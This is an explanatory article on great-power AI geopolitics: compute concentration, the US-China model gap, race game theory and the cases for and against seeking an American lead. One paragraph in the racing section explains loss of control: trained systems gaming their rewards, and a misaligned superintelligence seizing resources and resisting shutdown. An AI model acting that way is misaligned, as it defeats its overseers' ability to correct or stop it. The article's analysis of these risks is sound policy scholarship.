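# Great-power cooperation on AI and the case against seeking dominance

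## What cooperation and non-dominance mean in AI

Great-power cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) means agreement between the strongest states on how they will develop and use the technology, and on what they will not do with it. A great power is a state strong enough to shape world order on its own, which in AI chiefly means the United States and China. Statesmen, scholars and AI researchers have proposed measures ranging from a direct line for reporting accidents to a treaty that would halt some kinds of development. Many of them also defend non-dominance, the position that no state should seek or hold a lead in AI large enough to impose its will on the others.

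The opposing view, that a race is under way and the safe course is to win it, has had powerful backers in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

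The stakes depend on the kind of AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Rendall and colleagues define it, would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would far surpass the best humans at almost all mental work, perhaps by as much, they write, as humans surpass frogs or fieldmice. They consider superintelligence a theoretical possibility for now, but most of the fear of dominance is about what the first owner of a superintelligence could do.

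Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used nearly the same word, "super intelligence" (or "SI"), for AI in general. An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot.

### Why the question falls to two states

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply in large data centers, and few countries have enough. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in the research group Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. Other countries can rent or adapt models, but so far they have trained hardly any at that scale.

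The United States has far more AI hardware than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world has less than a fifth.

Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70 percent. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. The Chinese figure excludes computers that Chinese firms rent abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, and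 even the upper figure is less than a third of Google's total. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China.

China cannot soon make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the United States is vulnerable too, because almost all the computing power behind leading models depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The island's disputed status could also lead to war between the two powers.

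From a sevenfold difference in compute one might expect a wide gap between the models. The measured gap is a matter of months:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, stood 93 days behind.
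- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for open-weight models in general since January 2026, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was China's GLM-5.3.
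- The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

These figures measure different things. A percentage depends on the scale of the test. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi scored about 8 percent below the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Tests of hacking skill tend to show a larger gap than general ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, also found Moonshot's earlier model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Three to eight months is a fair summary of the gap between models the public can use, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how large the gap is between the models they keep to themselves. Among open-weight models, however, the best American one, Amazon Ergo, trailed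 Kimi by about three months.

The gap between American and Chinese AI capability is also not fixed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, the pseudonymous writer tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part comes through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If they are right about distillation, an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent.

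There is some recent evidence of this dependence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the Chinese company Z.ai's next flagship. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power. An American licensing rule of November 2026 threatens its access to that computing power.

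### Dominance, and three claims about it

Dominance is a lead in AI large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. The United States has several times China's compute and better models, but this lead is not dominance because it still cannot dictate to Beijing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how believers in dominance think a state would achieve it. In their view, AI will at some point do most of the work of AI research, and progress will then compound until even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader will use that advantage to develop drone swarms, missile defenses, and cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation. Eventually it will be able to disarm its opponents easily and stop their AI programs by force or threat. This position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

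Every step is open to dispute. The whole chain assumes that the owners of a superintelligence could control it, and people who reject that assumption expect the winner of the race to lose along with everyone else. Others, whom Amadori and colleagues group under a "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance between states. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. But governments can still fear dominance without being sure that it is possible.

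People who object to dominance may be making any of three claims:

1. A state should not race for dominance.
2. No state should be allowed to dominate.
3. Rules that no single state controls should govern AI.

One of these three views is about what a state tries to do, one is about how the world turns out, and one is about who writes the rules. A person can hold any one of them and reject the other two, but they are easy to confuse because the same people often hold all three.

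A defense official in the leading country might object only to racing, because she thinks it would squeeze out safety testing and might start a war. She wants her government to develop AI slowly, but she would not be sorry if it still ended up dominating the world, and she does not want a foreign committee writing its laws.

Her colleague trusts in the balance of power. He wants both powers to race as hard as they can, each hoping to win outright, because two rivals doing so tend to keep each other level, and if one does pull ahead, the rest can combine against it. He is appalled by the idea of anyone dominating the world, including his own country, but he supports racing for dominance and thinks treaties are worth very little.

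A lawyer might want an international body, controlled by no state, to set the tests that every frontier model must pass. Countries that obeyed could still race for as large a lead as they could get, and one might become far more powerful than the others, just as the same team can win a football league every year under impartial rules. This arrangement might not last, because a state strong enough to impose its will could also impose new rules. The lawyer's position is consistent even if the lawyer is wrong to expect that such a state would leave the rules alone.

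A plan can end in cooperation and still go against all three claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, would have the United States and its allies pull decisively ahead and only then offer China a deal. They would leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits with it, and in return China would accept a nonproliferation regime. So a government that says it favors cooperation on AI has not yet said when it would cooperate or on whose terms.

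### The security dilemma and arms control

A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind, even if neither side wants a fight. Export controls, the national rules that bar the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, are a mild example. Washington tightened them to protect its own position, and official sales of one Nvidia chip to China stopped. Within a year, Epoch AI notes, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, which gives Americans who already worried about Chinese chips a new reason to worry. AI makes security dilemmas worse in two ways. First, Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing measures of its capability are imprecise and often wrong, so each side has to guess and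 may guess high. Second, defense is hard to tell from attack. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The security dilemma explains a rivalry only if both sides mainly want to be safe. If one of them is seeking dominance, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance could be a mistake. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and much of their case depends on that judgment.

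Arms control, the classic way to ease a security dilemma, is a set of agreed limits between rivals on developing, holding or using dangerous technology. It does not require them to become friends or to disarm. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers in 1972 and stayed enemies for most of the next two decades. But each side must prefer a limit on both to a limit on neither, and each must be able to check whether the other is complying, which is called verification. In AI, a limit on development might cap the compute used to train a single model. A limit on holding might restrict who may keep a copy of the most capable models, and a limit on use might forbid letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on development are easier to verify than limits on holding, because a large data center is harder to hide than a copy of a model file.

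### The families of proposal

The main proposals fall into six families:

- Bilateral arms control: Washington and Beijing would negotiate limits on the most dangerous AI directly with each other, as the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged, with nuclear diplomacy as their model.
- A Chinese-led organization: states would work out common rules in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, which Beijing presents as part of an order that no country dominates.
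- Limits on development: governments would cap, halt or deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities (slowing is often called pacing), so that safety work can keep up.
- Deterrence: each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, an idea known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
- Joint development: rivals would build the most advanced systems together, so that none of them owned the result alone.
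- UN or coalition rules: the United Nations, or a smaller group of willing states and companies, would agree on standards and invite others to adopt them.

These families respond to different claims about dominance. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from dominating, and it needs no common rules. A bilateral treaty could end the race but still let two governments, whose territory holds more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, decide matters for everyone else. Other countries may not see domination by two as much better than domination by one, which is a large part of the appeal of the UN and, for some, of Shanghai.

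## Why racing for dominance could defeat the racers

The most careful opponents of racing for dominance appeal to self-interest rather than conscience. They grant that the prize may be enormous, but argue that even a state that cares about nobody else would be unwise to race for it.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues start from the possibility that AI will speed up AI research until superintelligence quickly follows, which those keen to race also believe. A government that expects this wants to build superintelligence before its rival does. But if it races, it could lose, provoke a war, or build a system that nobody controls.

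The most obvious danger is losing. At most one state can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. If a country's pursuit of dominance alarms a rival that had felt little urgency, and that rival speeds up and wins, the country will have brought about the outcome it feared.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Governments would put AI into their armed forces faster, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Cyberattacks could cripple one side's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a permanent advantage, though Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over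 it, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another to stop what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a race would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Loss of control over AI is the least familiar danger. Developers train AI by rewarding certain behavior, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behavior in training also doesn't prove that a system has the intended goal, because many different goals can produce the same behavior. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to take resources and resist being switched off, even without malice, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. A race makes loss of control more likely because it diverts time, money and staff from safety research, encourages secrecy,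 and discourages rivals from working together on safety. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious can go ahead and put everyone at risk.

Of these dangers, the argument rests mostly on loss of control, because it would ruin the winner too. Every race carries a risk of losing, and a government confident of winning will dismiss this warning. The risk of war depends on what the rival believes.

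### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to answer the objection that these arguments against racing are speculative. It argues only from the racer's own assumptions, which it accepts for the sake of argument. The title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Anyone who wants such a program must assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They must also assume that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake.

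A state can gain a decisive advantage from AI only if its military power leaps ahead suddenly. If that power grew gradually as AI improved, other states would build their own systems and keep up. The leap must also be large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival that sees such a leap coming faces a threat to its existence, so it will try to steal the technology and, if that fails, may use force. Tighter security at the racing state's laboratories could stop the rival from keeping pace through theft, but it would also give the rival a stronger motive to attack.

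Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack a country racing for superintelligence. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the racer has nobody to race against. The racer might hide its program, but that is hard to do when the program needs the world's largest data centers. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. This last point is a problem for people like Aschenbrenner, who want the United States to have a comfortable lead partly so that it can use some of that lead for safety work when it is needed.

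The leap in capability needed for dominance also makes AI harder to control. To beat every army in the world and whatever AI those armies had, a system would have to improve extremely fast, and a control method that worked on one version might fail on the next. If the state lost control, the damage would be as great as the military advantage, because the system could defeat any army, including the state's own.

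Even if the United States wins and keeps control, Katzke and Futerman point out that a particular person or group would run the system, perhaps a company, a project director or a branch of the security services. They would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier. The usual reason for wanting an American victory is to protect liberal democracy, which a program the government had rushed through in secret could destroy. This is a real objection to racing, but it is not decisive, because an American may prefer some risk of tyranny at home to certain subjection to a foreign tyranny. Katzke and Futerman do not compare the two.

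The argument about losing control of AI does not apply to people who expect a sudden leap but think AI will be easy to control, though the argument about war still does. Neither argument applies to people who expect gradual progress, but they have no reason to race for dominance either. Katzke and Futerman do not object to an ordinary effort to stay ahead in technology.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a racer who solves alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, would still face most of the dangers. Malicious people could misuse perfectly obedient AI. A rival could start a war. Many smaller shocks could add up until institutions collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to machines because everyone who refuses loses business. Laws, treaties and new habits might prevent these outcomes, but a race leaves too little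 time to develop them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leaves too little time for safety research. Racers often say that slowing down would achieve little, because researchers need more capable models to study and may soon need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and reach every level of capability knowing less. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model has become too dangerous to release, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

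### A model of the race

People worried that races could reduce safety before the present rivalry began. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this effect that is simple enough to solve.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

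A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. A team does not care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The teams are assumed to be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning each chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

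When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n* because it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero at complete safety.

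Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
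| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk of disaster grows with the enmity between teams and, usually, with the number of teams. However, extra teams make disaster less likely if skill matters much more for winning than cutting corners does, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and with more competitors a weak team is unlikely to win.

Surprisingly, teams can increase the risk of disaster by learning about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival just behind it drops precautions to stay ahead. When μ is 2 and two teams are at full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if they know neither team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

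Two bitter rivals who are similar in capability and watch each other closely are in a bad position. This does not mean they should refuse inspections. An inspection to confirm that a rival is not training a forbidden model checks what the rival is doing, not how capable it is, although in practice one visit may reveal both.

The model leaves out the option of not racing, which matters to states. Every team has to compete, and one of them always builds the AI, so the model can't be used to test whether any team would be better off without a race.

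### When holding back pays

An invented example can include the possibility of catastrophe. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.6 and there is no risk of catastrophe. A sole lead is worth 1, being behind is worth 0.1, and a catastrophe is a loss of 1 for each state. A state that races alone has a 90% chance of taking the lead, and if both race, each has an even chance.

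If no catastrophe happens, the average results are:

- for a lone racer, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91;
- for a state that holds back while the other races, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19;
- for each of two racers, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

To account for catastrophe, the calculation multiplies each result by the chance of avoiding it, then subtracts the chance that it happens. The chance of catastrophe rises from 5 percent with one racer to 10 percent with two in the low-risk case, and from 30 percent to 40 percent in the high-risk case.

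| What a state gets if | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| it races alone | 0.95 × 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.81 | 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 = 0.34 |
| it holds back alone | 0.95 × 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.13 | 0.7 × 0.19 − 0.3 = −0.17 |
| both race | 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 = −0.07 |

At low risk, two rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing brings a payoff of 0.81 instead of 0.60, and if the rival races, racing brings 0.40 instead of 0.13. Both states therefore race and get 0.40 each, although each would get 0.60 if both held back.

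At high risk, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets a payoff of 0.60 by holding back too and only 0.34 by racing. If the rival races, racing too is slightly better, with a payoff of −0.07 rather than −0.17. This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, which here are that both states hold back or both race. Both states prefer the first, but either may race if it doubts the other will hold back.

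The two games require different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 0.21 by cheating. The agreement needs a penalty larger than that, which might be sanctions or a believable threat to resume racing soon enough to erase the cheater's lead. In the stag hunt, neither state wants to cheat if the other keeps the agreement, but each has to be confident enough that the other will keep it. With these numbers, holding back gains a state 0.26 if its rival also holds back and loses it 0.10 if its rival races, so holding back is the better choice as long as the rival is at least 27 percent likely to do the same.

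Katzke and Futerman believe that the real race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They conclude that a treaty would hardly need enforcement and that checks on compliance could be far from perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, but they write that enforcement would have to be very strong if a state thought a small violation could bring it dominance.

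One game turns into the other only if racing alone is worse for a state than shared restraint. Suppose the risk is 5 percent with one racer but 40 percent with two. A state still prefers racing alone (0.81) to shared restraint (0.60), but if its rival is racing, it would rather stay out (0.13) than join in (−0.07). Each state will then try to scare the other off, as in the game of chicken. Showing that a race between two would be terrible therefore does not show that restraint serves a state's interest.

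In the tables of *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. It changes only when they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance, and raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own. They say only the order of the numbers matters, but someone who disagrees about the value of a lead will order them differently.

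Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a fuller version, in which one state can be ahead of the other and a catastrophe can be much worse than any defeat. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses develops AI safely but more slowly, and may still win. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were almost nine times as bad. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt.

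In the model, a large lead creates another problem. If one state would win nine times in ten at equal effort, and catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the other state races. The leader has little to gain from cutting corners, but the state behind can catch up only by cutting them. If the United States is the leader, its caution alone would not stop the other state from racing.

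### How sure the odds are, and who believes them

Everything so far depends on the risk of catastrophe, *p*, which nobody can measure. In the invented example, a lone racer gets 0.91 − 1.91*p*, which falls below 0.60 when *p* passes 16 percent. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 percent as a compromise between surveys. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more. No survey is precise enough to distinguish 15 percent from 17, but with these payoffs a state should race at 15 percent and hold back at 17.

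The severity of a catastrophe matters at least as much. Raising its assumed harm from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 16 percent to about 5 percent. The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simpler rule, which counts a world without superintelligence as zero. The game then becomes a stag hunt at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad, and at 50 percent if it is equally bad.

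Governments may not share the common view that extinction is far worse than coming second. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. A commenter on the forum essay added that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging may see the choice as one between dying and living more or less forever, and so value winning far more than the country does.

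The fear of losing has almost no effect on which game the states are playing, but it increases how much they must trust each other to cooperate. If being behind is worth −0.5 instead of 0.1, the high-risk case remains a stag hunt, but a state must think its rival is at least 49 percent likely to hold back, up from 27 percent, before it has reason to do the same. Alarm about what a rival would do with a lead can therefore wreck an agreement that both sides want.

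Uncertainty about the odds is not by itself a reason to race. A government that gives equal weight to the low-risk and high-risk figures should act as if the risk were 17.5 percent with one racer and 25 percent with two, just enough to make the game a stag hunt. But to hold back, it would need to be about 88 percent sure that its rival would hold back too. Near the threshold, states gain little from restraint and lose a lot if they misplace their trust, so a treaty would need the best inspections there.

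Doubt among leaders is a more serious problem, because one doubting government is enough to cause a race. Suppose one government believes the high-risk figures and the other believes the low ones. The doubter races whatever the other does. The believer knows this and races too, because its payoff is −0.07 if it races and −0.17 if it holds back, even though it puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent. Reassurance can't prevent this, so the believer must either persuade the doubter that the risk is high or make racing worse for it than holding back.

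Models often assume this problem away. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. They find that countries tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and they expect this to continue until countries can base cooperation on common knowledge of the dangers. Roussel and colleagues think concern about the dangers is spreading, and cite polls, open letters, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit. But the government actions they cite all date from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Rendall and colleagues also say that success could breed complacency, just as the long absence of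 nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

Even if a leader considers each step of the race safe, the race as a whole may not be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models catastrophic risk as accumulating during the race and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation. If ten successive generations of AI each carry a 2 percent risk, the combined risk is about 18 percent, which is above the threshold in the example.

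The remaining weak point is the value of a lead, and doubt about it favors restraint. If a sole lead is worth less than about 0.75, rather than 1, even the low-risk case becomes a stag hunt. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that disappears so quickly. The more recent measurements, which put the lead at three to eight months, do not suggest that leads have become durable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that spies can steal a model. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined state.

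They also question whether a small lead could be decisive. They suggest that a state with AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The best answer is that AI may start to advance through these levels much faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think it likely that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and it would grow if the leader's AI kept accelerating the leader's research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI is hardest to control when it is improving that fast, so the state that wins the race might not end up with the advantage.

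## The case for gaining a lead first

The most capable advocates of an American lead agree that a close race to superintelligence would be dangerous. They conclude that the United States should gain a large lead. That would give it time for safety work and let it negotiate with China later from a position of strength.

### The free world must prevail

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. His example of what a technological lead can do was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected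 superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

He especially feared what a dictator would do with such a lead. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or join a revolt. Robots built to obey would do neither, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever. Aschenbrenner wrote that he trusted democracy because it leaves room for experiment and for correcting mistakes. His case did not depend on American values being superior, and he wrote that he did not know what the right values were.

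He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Two governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a lead of a few months might never close. Each would be tempted to start a secret crash program and would suspect the other of having one. In his view, Cold War arms control worked despite this temptation because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater gained little by building a few more. A cheater gains far more if both sides have agreed to hold nothing, or if the technology is changing quickly. This is a strong argument against any treaty that a state could break unnoticed for several months, but it is much weaker if inspectors would notice within weeks or if a lead of a few months is not decisive.

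Two and a half years later, Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China look mixed. He thought China might make enough older-generation chips to compete, and might outbuild the United States in data centers because it adds electricity capacity much faster. So far it has done neither. But he also warned that America would lose its advantage in ideas through poor security, and Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones despite the shortage of chips. Aschenbrenner considered two years a healthy lead and thought two months would leave no margin for safety.

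### The entente

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more collective strategy, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, who opposes the strategy, quotes its main passage in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become more isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

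Amodei asked for less than Aschenbrenner. The forum essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority", which need not mean the power to disarm everyone else. The lead could even be temporary, though he hoped democracies might make it last. Amadori and colleagues quote his name for that result, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests. He also reported that some people in Washington policy circles privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

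Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner took nuclear diplomacy as a model for sharing benefits. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, announced in 1953, helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner thought that this bargain, backed by American military power, was the only one that had been shown to work. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg also want the United States to stay ahead, but they draw the opposite lesson in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They point out that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. An entente would face a similar problem, because a country with generous access to the coalition's models could use their answers to train its own.

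Amodei once worried more about the race itself. Triolo notes his 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was more concerned about a global totalitarian dictatorship. He described himself as skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, since even dictators do not want terrorists to start a plague. In September 2026, he called for slowing frontier AI development.

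### What a lead would buy

The simplest benefit of a lead is time. Aschenbrenner thought the leader might have to stop for six months, just when AI was improving fastest, to make sure its systems were under control. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead. American models now lead Chinese ones by three to eight months, so the same pause would leave them somewhere between two months ahead and three months behind. The lead would shrink less if Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, and more if spies could steal the leader's latest model during the pause.

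A national lead also does not give any one company time to work on safety. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If OpenAI stops for six months and Google does not, China being far behind does little to help OpenAI. The United States can spend its lead on safety only if all its leading companies slow down together, and that probably requires a law. Such a law need not reduce the lead much. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. The estimate excludes a full pause, which most supporters of a pause want only if China joins. If the estimate is even roughly right, people who want a lead for the sake of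 safety have little reason to oppose safety rules.

Advocates also expect a lead to bring bargaining power. Aschenbrenner reasoned that China would accept American terms once it knew it could not win. But the offer would be hard to time. China may refuse an early offer because it still hopes to catch up, and if Washington waits until victory is certain, China may attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and wanted to offer a deal partly to prevent a desperate act of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and could then either intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Triolo thinks the first target might be Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI and relied on Taiwanese chips, it might move against an island it would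 otherwise have left alone.

Even if China did not attack, it would have to trust a much stronger America to keep its promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might solve this problem by helping states make binding commitments, but China could hardly rely on a method that does not yet exist.

The remaining benefit is democratic control. If somebody is going to own the most powerful technology in history, it seems better if the owner has to face elections, courts and a free press. This is the hardest part of the case to answer, because an opponent of racing has to say what happens if an autocracy builds superintelligence instead. But the argument assumes that the democracy stays democratic. Amodei recognized this in his January essay, whose central demand, as The Decoder summarizes it, is that democracies should use AI only in ways that do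 not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The argument also assumes that the government wants to use its lead for safety, which Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for taking for granted.

### Export controls

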